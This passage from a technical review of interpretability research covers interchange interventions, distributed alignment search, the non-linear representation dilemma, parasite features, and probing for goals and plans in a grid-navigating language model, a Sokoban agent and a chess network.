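where the columns of R are the axes that carry the variable. In the adding network, R is the single direction (1/√2, 1/√2). The source's activations minus the base's are (15, 3) − (6, 0) = (9, 3), and the part of this difference that lies along R is (6, 6). Adding it to (6, 0) gives (12, 6), as in the table.

The researcher still has to supply the high-level model, where in the network to look, and the number of axes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns the number of axes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general form of the method, in which each variable has its own subspace and one more subspace holds activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

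An alignment map doesn't have to be a rotation, or even linear. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved scores in a competition to locate variables in language models. Muratore and Mathis (2026) nevertheless use only linear maps in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, arguing that success with a non-linear map shows less about the network.

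### Finding information, finding its use, and building it in

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues (2021) construct a network that adds x, y and z. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and its output copies the second unit. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit. But in one example, replacing that unit's value with its value from another input leaves the output at 6, when it would change to 12 if the network used the unit to compute the sum.

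They found a similar difference in BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With probes, they could read the relation between the two sentences' object phrases almost everywhere they looked, but swaps showed that the model used this information in only a few of those places. Likewise, finding the cheese's position in a mouse's network with a probe doesn't show that the mouse uses it to steer.

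Interchange intervention training uses the same swaps to change a network rather than study it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, adjust a network's weights until its outputs after swaps match those of a chosen high-level model. Their smallest example is a network that outputs yes only if two inputs, a and b, are both 1. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.45a + 0.05b and h2 = 0.05a + 0.5b, and it outputs yes if their sum is greater than 1.

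This network is right on all four possible inputs, but it fails some swaps under the hypothesis that h1 carries a and h2 carries b. For example, suppose the base has a = 0 and b = 1, and we copy h1 from a source with a = 1 and b = 0. The high-level model then has a = b = 1 and predicts yes, but the hidden units add up to only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs no. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, for an IIA of 81.25%. A single training update raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's yes-or-no output on any of the four inputs.

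The method also did better than the alternatives the researchers tried on three larger tasks involving images, commands in a grid world, and logical relations between sentences. However, a high score after such training reflects what the researchers built in, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training would have produced the same variable.

### An early success and a warning

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks trained to do the same equality task as the hand-built network described earlier. They hypothesised that the networks compute whether each pair is equal and then compare the two results. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of up to 100% for this hypothesis. The best result from searching through groups of neurons was 60%, and the groups closest to the learned rotation scored 73%. The rival hypothesis, that a layer stores the identity of the first object, never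 scored above 55% (chance is about 50%). These scores are the best of three runs on the data used to learn the rotation, so scores on new pairs might be lower.

The same paper shows that a high IIA can be misleading, using a version of BERT trained on sentences that differ in one word. The hypothesised variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and it reached an IIA of 100%. But the researchers could split the part of the network that carried this variable into two smaller parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The network was storing the two words there, and the relation passed the test because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. In the equality network, a similar split scored only 51%, so that network does seem to have stored the relation itself.

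### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* applies DAS to the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The study also covers weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. For the month questions, the high-level model has variables for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make Llama answer December.

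The researchers trained DAS at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, separately for each task and variable. Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, IIA was above 95% for both the starting month and the number of months. Just after it, IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while the resulting month could now be swapped almost perfectly. The other tasks showed a similar pattern, which suggests that this block combines the two inputs.

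Swaps between different tasks then showed what the block computes. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, which is month 14 if you keep counting past December. When they copied activations from "six months after August" into a sum, Llama tended to answer 14. Across swaps from month questions into sums, it gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

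Llama therefore adds the numbers first and converts the total to a month later. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months in a circle, but at the end of the prompt, probes could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. This suggests that Llama does not add by moving round the circle. The researchers also found that 28 of the units in the layer 18 block, about 0.2%, account for most of the block's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other units in the block left it at 86%.

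The month and the total describe the same activations at different levels of detail. Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so the month is enough to predict Llama's answers to questions about months. It is too coarse to predict what happens when someone copies the activations into an addition problem, where 3 and 15 give different answers. Total cholesterol likewise had a definite effect on one disease but not on another. A researcher who swapped activations only between month questions would have had a nearly perfect score and no reason to look for the finer variable.

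The study covers one model and questions that count forward, and it doesn't trace how 14 becomes February.

### Results on a common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same models, variables and pairs of inputs. One task is to find where a model represents the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the base input labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source input labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If a swap transfers the position, the model should answer A, the base's fourth label. If it transfers the source's answer label instead, the model should answer D.

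Another task is to find the "carry" in two-digit addition. 17 + 25 carries a one to the tens, and 30 + 47 carries a zero. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The table gives IIA in the best layer. Its last column uses a method by Muratore and Mathis that doesn't need a full high-level model. The researcher lists the answers that the variable can produce and states which of them a swap should give. The method takes the expected answer from the network itself.

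| Variable and model | Random directions | All activations at one place | DAS | Muratore and Mathis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position of the answer, science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 33% | 72% | 84% | 92% |
| position of the answer, simple questions, Gemma-2 2B | 33% | 77% | 93% | 92% |
| carry, Llama-3.1 8B | 26% | 45% | 65% | 64% |
| carry, Gemma-2 2B | 26% | 35% | 35% | 46% |

DAS performed best overall among the methods Mueller and colleagues tested. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features without a guiding hypothesis, did no better than individual neurons. With the same data and training budget, DAS and the newer method perform about equally well.

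The position of the answer seems to be a real variable in these models, but the evidence for a carry variable is weak. Half of the benchmark's addition pairs are random, and for about half of those the swap shouldn't change the answer. The swap should change the answer for every pair in the non-random half. A swap that does nothing would therefore score about 25%, close to the score for random directions and not far below the results for Gemma.

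Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that linear methods miss. The first explanation is plausible for Llama because the 28 units in the study of its addition fall into groups that track the total in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10 and so on. A network that adds this way may not need a separate carry.

Muratore and Mathis also point out that IIA uses only the high-level model's output after a swap, not its internal steps. In the adding example, a high-level model that computes P by starting at x and counting up y times would get the same score as one that adds x and y directly.

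### What a score averages over

An IIA score, such as 95%, depends on the inputs tested and how researchers intervene. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers specify both before testing and report how uncertain the score is. With n independent random swaps, a simple bound puts the true average within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the measured one, with 95% confidence. That margin is about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 swaps, and narrowing it to one point requires about 18,400.

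That guarantee assumes the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good will tend to overstate it. Asiaee gives intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. One version also accounts for how much the results vary. In one experiment, it needed 93 tests to establish a score of at least 90%, while a simpler version needed 1,219. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, if they reweight the results to match the original distribution.

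The choice of intervention can affect the result far more than sampling error. Asiaee reduced one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and checked whether the smaller network responded to swaps as the original did. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different interventions.

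The choice of inputs has a similar effect. Mueller and colleagues exclude every example in which the model answers either input incorrectly, so their scores provide little evidence about how the model makes mistakes. Muratore and Mathis examined such mistakes by copying the position of the answer from one science question to another. When Gemma had answered the source question wrongly, a subspace trained on the correct answers reproduced Gemma's wrong answer 72.1% of the time. Training the subspace on Gemma's own probabilities raised this to 85.9%. Researchers who want to know what a network represents should therefore train the subspace on the network's actual outputs, including its mistakes.

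They also tested whether a subspace found on one kind of question works on another. They found the subspace for the answer's position using questions with lettered options, then relabelled the options with digits. Copying the position from a digit-labelled question into a lettered one worked more than 92% of the time, but copying it the other way worked less than half the time. Gemma answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly, so it must have been relying partly on something other than this subspace, which tests on lettered questions alone would not have shown.

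Each swap changes an object-level variable in a single run, while the network's weights and the rules of its environment stay the same. Even a perfect score therefore supports only the object-level variables in a model of an agent. A causal definition of agency requires interventions that test how the network's policy would change if its actions had different consequences, and none of these scores covers them.

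## Can a network pass the test without using the variable?

The adding network from the previous section passes the test without using the variable P = x + y. Its hidden units are h1 = P + z and h2 = P − z, and swapping their average, which equals P, gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% for the hypothesis that the network uses P. But the network computes the sum of all three digits in one step, as h1, and its output copies h1 and does not depend on h2.

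The swap succeeds only because of h2, which no later part of the network uses. If we fix h2 at 0 for every input, the network's outputs stay the same, but the same swap, with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), now changes h1 from 6 to 10.5 instead of 12. In the original network, the swap used h2 to work out P and then wrote the change into h1, even though the network has no connection from h2 to h1.

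### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

The adding example needed only a rotation, but causal abstraction also allows more flexible alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if nothing else restricts the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem covers the swaps researchers normally make, which use values that arise on real inputs. It has five assumptions:

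- Someone could in principle list all the inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights, ignoring rounding. In a small trained network, they compared 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations.
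- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a separate place, in the right order, with a place to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that performs the algorithm's computation. Suppose the adding network had a layer that stored x, y and z separately. The map gives each input a code and stores the whole code in every coordinate, so (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123) and (4, 5, 7) becomes (457, 457). The researcher can then assign the first coordinate to P, because the code determines P. For example, if the code is 457, P is 4 + 5 = 9.

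Swapping the first coordinate from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) gives (457, 123). No ordinary input has this mixed code, so the map's designer can choose which activations it stands for. The high-level model predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so the designer picks activations that make the network output 12. The third assumption guarantees that some exist, and since tiny changes to them don't change the output, there are infinitely many. Each mixed code can therefore have its own activations, which keeps the map invertible.

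A researcher who believes the network first computes Q = y + z and then adds x can use the same trick. That model predicts 1 + 12 = 13, so the designer assigns (457, 123) to activations that produce 13. Both hypotheses then have an IIA of 100%. Q fails in the original adding network only because its layer merges x and y, which violates the second assumption.

The proof needs the last assumption only for runs that no swap has altered. Since mixed codes can represent any activations, a flexible map can also get a high score on a network that can't do the task.

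### High scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested this on the equality task, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. Their networks had three layers of 16 units and were over 99% accurate. They compared individual units, rotations and a flexible map, which was a ten-layer invertible neural network. They measured IIA on swaps they had not used to train the maps.

With the flexible map, IIA for the two equalities was close to perfect in every layer. With rotations, it was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, so a researcher using only rotations might conclude that the network no longer stored the equalities separately by then. In networks with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA in the first layer, compared with about 50% by chance. Simpler maps scored higher as the networks learned the task.

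The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it. The flexible map failed in one case, with IIA staying at around 50% for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of those same swaps right, but with 1.28 million, it never got more than 55% of them right. The map was probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

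The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Copying this variable's value from a sentence in which the first-named person gives should change the answer to Kristi.

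Of the four model sizes, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with random weights, all four reached an IIA of 100% in the middle layer. After training, the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters scored lower than they had with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these smaller models' activations become so similar that the map has trouble extracting the information it needs.

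The researchers also followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, even when the model's weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. The eight-layer map's score is therefore almost no evidence of what the model has learned. The complexity of the simplest map that succeeds is more informative.

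### Parasite features

The problem remains even if researchers use only linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes false variables that a linear map creates by joining two unrelated directions in a network's activations. One direction separates the inputs into groups, and moving along the other changes the output.

The researchers' thought experiment starts with a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects. They add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

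Let n be the activation along the direction for number. The model outputs "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. Let g be the activation of the unused gender unit, which is −3 for a man and +3 for a woman. The base sentence begins "The man next to the counter" and the source begins "The woman next to the counter". Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 in each.

We now swap along the diagonal, replacing g + n and leaving g − n alone. In the base, g + n is −4 and g − n is −2. In the source, g + n is 2. After the swap, g + n = 2 and g − n = −2, so g is 0 and n is +2. The number activation has moved from −1 to +2, and the model now outputs "are". It looks as though changing the subject's gender made the verb plural.

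This is only one swap. Suppose the hypothesised rule is that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. There are four kinds of swap to check:

| Base | Source | n after the swap | Model says | Rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | −1 | is | is |
| man | woman | +2 | are | are |
| woman | man | −4 | is | is |
| woman | woman | −1 | is | are |

If the four kinds of swap are equally common, IIA is 75%. A researcher who only swapped between men and women would measure 100%. No map can reach 100% on all four kinds, because copying a sentence's activations into the same sentence changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is" after "the woman", which differs from the algorithm's answer. A complete match is possible only if the network's outputs already match the algorithm's without any swaps.

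The size of the effect depends on the kind of map. For any linear map, swapping one coordinate gives

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction the swap reads, w is the direction it writes to, and r · w = 1. In a rotation, r and w are the same, so at most half the difference in g can become a change in n. If g were only −0.5 for men and +0.5 for women, the best rotation would move n from −1 to −0.5, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can read g alone and write three times the difference into n, which moves n from −1 to +2.

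Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can do this reliably if the groups of inputs are tight and far enough apart. For example, suppose n normally lies between −1 and 1, and the output is certain to change once n goes above 2 or below −2. Adding just over 3 to n then always changes the output. If the groups differ by at least 6 in g, the map needs to add just over half of that difference to n. If g varies by at most 0.1 within a group, the same map moves n by at most about 0.05 when both inputs come from that group, which is too little to reach the threshold. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but they need a larger separation because they can't amplify the difference.

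### Verbs and two-digit sums

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real language models, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations and then applies a general linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the map could use a subject's gender to control the verb's number, and its effect was stronger than a rotation's. They trained the map to leave the verb's odds unchanged in swaps between sentences whose subjects had the same gender, so they did not test the full rule in the table.

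Results were mixed in two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map made the target verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with 8 times for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 12 for the flexible map and 13 for a rotation. So a rotation alone may be enough to find a parasite feature in some models.

It is implausible that gender controls verb number in English. The other main experiment tested a more plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition, which should change the answer by 10. Rotations had not reliably located the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map produced the expected answers on most new sums.

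Three checks suggest that this was a parasite feature:

- **Where ordinary inputs lie.** The researchers moved activations around the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. When they looked for the real number feature in Pythia, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.
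- **Removing the plane.** Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. This is good evidence that Llama doesn't need the plane, though language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.
- **Asking for nonsense.** The researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9. Each version worked at least 96.6% of the time.

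The last check is the most convincing, because no sensible method of addition uses a carry that adds 7. If the map can make the carry add 7, then being able to make it add 10 is weak evidence that Llama carries tens. Llama might still represent a carry variable non-linearly.

In another experiment, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to associate entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative". Copying the topic from a sentence about breakfast into one about a concert should then make "negative" more likely, even though both sentences express praise. On nouns and adjectives that were not used to train the map, swapping topics made the target answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

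### Does it matter if a swap uses an unused direction?

A similar dispute began before *Parasite Features*. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 of "interpretability illusions" in swaps of this kind. Their cases involve two directions, one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that can change the output but doesn't normally vary between inputs. A swap along a direction between the two activates a pathway that the network wasn't using. Makelov and colleagues considered such a swap misleading because it depends on the first direction, which has no effect on the output.

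Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly along an unused direction. For example, a network might store a variable v in two units, while the next layer reads only one of them. Swapping both units is still a valid way to change v, even though only one of the swapped values affects the next layer.

We can sometimes tell such cases apart by swapping only the part that the network reads. The swap still works for v because that unit contains v by itself. In the verb example, the swap does nothing because the network reads only n, which is the same for the man and the woman. In the adding network, swapping h1 alone works for only 10% of pairs. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that a swap isn't misleading just because it involves an unused direction.

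Checking for unnatural activations is less useful in a real language model, because few directions are completely unused. A model uses the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", even if it doesn't use it for the verb. The direction for number is also active in ordinary sentences, so a swap may produce activations much like those the model produces by itself, and the check could miss the problem.

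*Parasite Features* instead calls a feature parasitic if it joins two directions that are causally unrelated in the network's own computation. The paper doesn't fully define "causally unrelated", but it gives two signs: the features have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other controls the output. We can use our knowledge of English to judge whether gender and verb number are related, but we may have no such knowledge when a network does something nobody understands.

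Even a swap that uses no suspicious directions may not identify a single algorithm. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. This is harmless if one algorithm is a less detailed version of another. For example, a model that checks both pairs in the equality task is compatible with one that specifies only the first check. But a model that computes x + y first and one that computes y + z first are different descriptions of how a network adds. If both fit, we can't tell from the swaps which description is true.

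### Which maps should count?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem about computers. They argued that if any mapping between physical states and a program's states is allowed, almost any object can count as running almost any program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a stricter account based on causal abstraction. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if we can re-describe the system's variables, using an acceptable kind of map, so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. A claim about implementation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which maps are acceptable.

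Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a circuit for the equality task. One gate checks whether the first pair is equal. Another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No gate checks the second pair. But the two gates have the same value exactly when the second pair is equal, so a map can re-describe the circuit as one that checks each pair and compares the results. To make the first pair count as different, an experimenter has to change the values of both gates. They ask whether we should say that the circuit implements the two-step algorithm. The adding network raises the same question, since it also computes its answer directly and has another unit that doesn't affect the output.

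They also discuss three conditions for part of a system to represent something: the part should carry the relevant information, the system should use that information for the task, and the part should be able to get things wrong. They suggest that parts matched to an algorithm's variables meet the first two. Parasite features are counterexamples if all linear maps are acceptable. The gender unit carries information about gender and passes some swap tests, but the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. Their account usefully makes the choice of map explicit, but the definition alone doesn't determine which maps are acceptable.

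The usual restriction is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the construction in the triviality theorem, because a linear map can't assign each mixed code to whatever activations give the right answer. Some evidence supports this choice. In the largest Pythia model, results from linear maps tracked the model's accuracy much more closely than results from flexible maps did. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to use a non-linear representation of a causal variable, though they cited small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly.

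However, a linear map sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy, so it may have been learning part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues find the pattern suggestive, but say they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. A strict limit on the maps could also miss real variables. It makes false matches harder but doesn't rule them out, since even linear maps can find parasite features.

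A compromise is to plot how IIA rises as the map becomes more complex. Researchers who use probes have argued about a similar trade-off for years without agreeing on how much complexity to allow. The plot would still help readers distinguish a variable that a rotation can find from one that needs an eight-layer network.

### New inputs, untrained networks and nonsense rules

Testing a map on new inputs can show whether it has memorised its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some sentences and tested it on sentences with none of the same names, IIA was low. Their earlier scores of 100% came from new sentences with names used in training. The map had therefore learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for who gives and who receives.

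Testing on new inputs is good at catching a map that memorises, but it doesn't expose every false match. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors, so the untrained network's score of over 80% came from objects the map had never seen. Parasite features also worked on new sums, nouns and adjectives. A parasite feature can generalise as well as a real variable, because a direction that separates food from entertainment will probably do so for new words too, and a direction that controls the answer will keep controlling it.

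Another control is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the map scores just as high there, its score on the trained network can't be evidence of anything that network has learned. This control would have revealed the problem with the eight-layer maps in Pythia, which scored about as well before training as after. It takes little extra work, and any study that uses a flexible map should include it.

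A large gap between the trained and untrained networks is less conclusive. It shows that training made the match easier, but the change might not involve the hypothesised variable. For example, a model might learn its direction for verb number during training. A map that joined this direction to gender would then do much better on the trained model than on the untrained one, even though the trained model didn't use gender to choose the verb.

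For parasite features, a better comparison is to keep the trained network and test a hypothesis that nobody believes, as the researchers did when they made the carry add 7. If the map also succeeds with the nonsense hypothesis, its success with the original one is weak evidence that the network uses the variable. A failure makes the original result more credible, although the network may have lacked a suitable pair of directions for the nonsense rule. This control also requires some idea of which rules are nonsense.

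### What this means for finding goals

These results matter for agency because a researcher may want to show that a network contains a variable for its goal. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese. On one account, it represents the cheese's square as its target and picks the move that leads there. On another, it follows a fixed rule of going right if the cheese is on the right. Both accounts predict the same moves in every ordinary run. If the assumptions of the triviality theorem hold, an unrestricted map can match the mouse's network to either account, so a perfect score for the first account is no evidence that the mouse has a target.

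Linear maps leave a narrower but more realistic risk. A network that chooses moves will usually have directions in its activations that favour particular moves. It may also represent many features of the maze, such as wall colour, that don't affect its choice. Suppose a researcher thinks the mouse has different goals in blue and grey mazes. A linear map could combine the direction for wall colour with the direction for left and right, so that copying activations from a blue maze into a grey one made the mouse turn round. The researcher might then report having changed the mouse's goal, even though only the map connected colour to movement.

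This mistake would be harder to spot than the one about verbs. We know that gender doesn't make English verbs plural, but we usually don't know which features of a situation bear on an unfamiliar network's goals. The mistake would also carry over into a causal model of the agent. If an analyst used the supposed goal as a variable, Kenton and colleagues' procedure could label it a utility or a decision even though the network never used it to choose a move.

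## What have studies found inside networks that pursue goals?

An analyst who wants to describe a network as an agent might look inside it for variables that play four roles. For the mouse on the icy floor, they would be:

- a belief about the state, such as where the cheese is
- a belief about what actions do, such as how often a move succeeds on the ice
- a plan, meaning the moves the mouse is going to make
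- a target or utility, such as wanting the cheese instead of the right-hand square

The causal definition of agency doesn't require a system to contain beliefs, plans or a utility, because it depends only on how the policy responds to changes. These matter if the analyst wants to build the causal model from the network's own activations. Researchers have found good candidates for beliefs about the state and for plans, and weaker ones for beliefs about what actions do. Nobody seems to have isolated a utility that a network learned for itself.

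### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model moved through a grid towards a goal square, one step at a time. It received the whole grid as text and reasoned briefly before each step. It made ten trips through each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops.

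The researchers trained probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. For each square, a probe received the activations and the square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square held the model's marker, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time overall. On grids 11 squares wide, it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The non-linear probe nearly always labelled the true goal square as a goal, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too. Its best guesses for the positions of the goal and the marker were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

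Arghal and colleagues infer that the model stores the map non-linearly, but the comparison doesn't show this, because the linear probe would have failed even if the code were very simple. Suppose one unit held the goal's column and another held its row. To recognise the goal, a probe would have to check whether a square's coordinates matched those two numbers. A linear probe only adds up weighted inputs, so a change in the activations shifts its score for "goal" by the same amount on every square and can't change which square scores highest. When the probes had to predict a single number instead, the distance to the goal, the linear probe did almost as well as the non-linear one. Its average error was 3.4 steps, compared with 3.2 for the non-linear probe.

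### Do the moves fit the map or the grid?

If the model acts on a slightly wrong map, some of its mistakes should make sense on that map. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on both the true grid and the decoded map.

| Grid width | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the true grid that are optimal on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
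| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The true grid explains the moves slightly better at every size. The researchers emphasise the last column, which averages 57.9%, and conclude that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the reverse pattern is at least as strong. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid at the smallest size and 61.1% at the largest. Some mistakes will also look right on a wrong map by chance, since two of the four moves are often optimal on an open floor. Repeating the comparison using maps with random errors of a similar size would show how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

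The decoded map scores higher than the true grid when the researchers allow several candidate positions for the marker and the goal. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty. However, each extra candidate can make more moves count as optimal. For example, if the goal is to the upper right on an open floor, the best moves are up and right. Adding a candidate goal to the lower left makes all four moves count as optimal. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the map.

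### Does the model have a plan?

The same study trained small networks to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The networks predicted all ten at once so that they couldn't build a plausible route from their own earlier guesses. The best network got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, and 41.5% of the time using activations from before. It got the first five moves all right more often with the activations from before the reasoning, but still only 7.3% of the time.

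Arghal and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing, which would predict five moves correctly about 0.1% of the time. That baseline is too easy to beat, because routes often go straight. If each move repeated the last one with probability 0.7, for example, always predicting "right" would get all five moves correct about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.7⁴). The result for the next move is more convincing, though after reasoning the model has usually settled on that move already.

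The activations may contain a plan, or only a map from which the decoder works out a route. The researchers argue that a decoder that solved the maze itself should improve with size, but one with four layers did no better overall than one with two. This is some evidence for a plan, although the larger decoder may have needed more than the 3,000 training trips it was given.

All these results rest on probes, which can find information that the model doesn't use. In a preliminary intervention, the researchers swapped the model's activations between pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the marker and had no optimal move in common. Swapping at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probes had worked. Swapping at every layer changed the move, but only when the swap was made at the tokens for the grid or at the last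 token before the answer. The move stayed the same in all 144 control swaps, which shouldn't have changed it.

Replacing the grid's tokens at every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't locate a variable for the goal. It is also hard to tell why the single-layer swaps failed. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information may be spread over several layers. The model can also still reread its own text after reasoning.

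### Plans in a Sokoban network

The evidence for a plan is much stronger in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what moves do. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

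The researchers guessed that the network plans with two variables per square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either variable is "never" if the step or push won't happen. Linear probes predicted both variables far better from the network's activations than from the board itself. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes that led boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, the decoded plan became more accurate over those steps.

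They then changed the plan. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to one square at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with the success rate when they added random vectors of similar length.

| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
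|---|---|---|---|
| player walks the long way | 94.6% (random 33.7%) | 90.1% (random 29.8%) | 98.8% (random 27.8%) |
| player pushes a box the long way | 56.2% (random 31.5%) | 72.7% (random 30.9%) | 80.6% (random 4.1%) |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough. The result is clearest for interventions on layer 3 for pushing boxes, where random vectors almost never worked. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route.

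These variables work well as a plan, but it is less clear that they include beliefs about what actions do. The variable for boxes predicts where a box will go given what the player is about to do. A belief about actions would also have to cover the results of pushes that the player won't make. The variables also don't explain why the network has the goal of getting boxes onto targets. An analyst could use them as decisions in a causal model, but would have to take the utility from the rules of the game.

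### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reported signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally searches through possible continuations, but the researchers studied only the network that proposes moves. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's.

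They then swapped activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. In the middle layers, the square that mattered most was often the one the player would move to on their next turn, after the opponent's reply. Swapping that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares lowered the log odds by 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. A probe could also predict the player's next-turn move with 92% accuracy.

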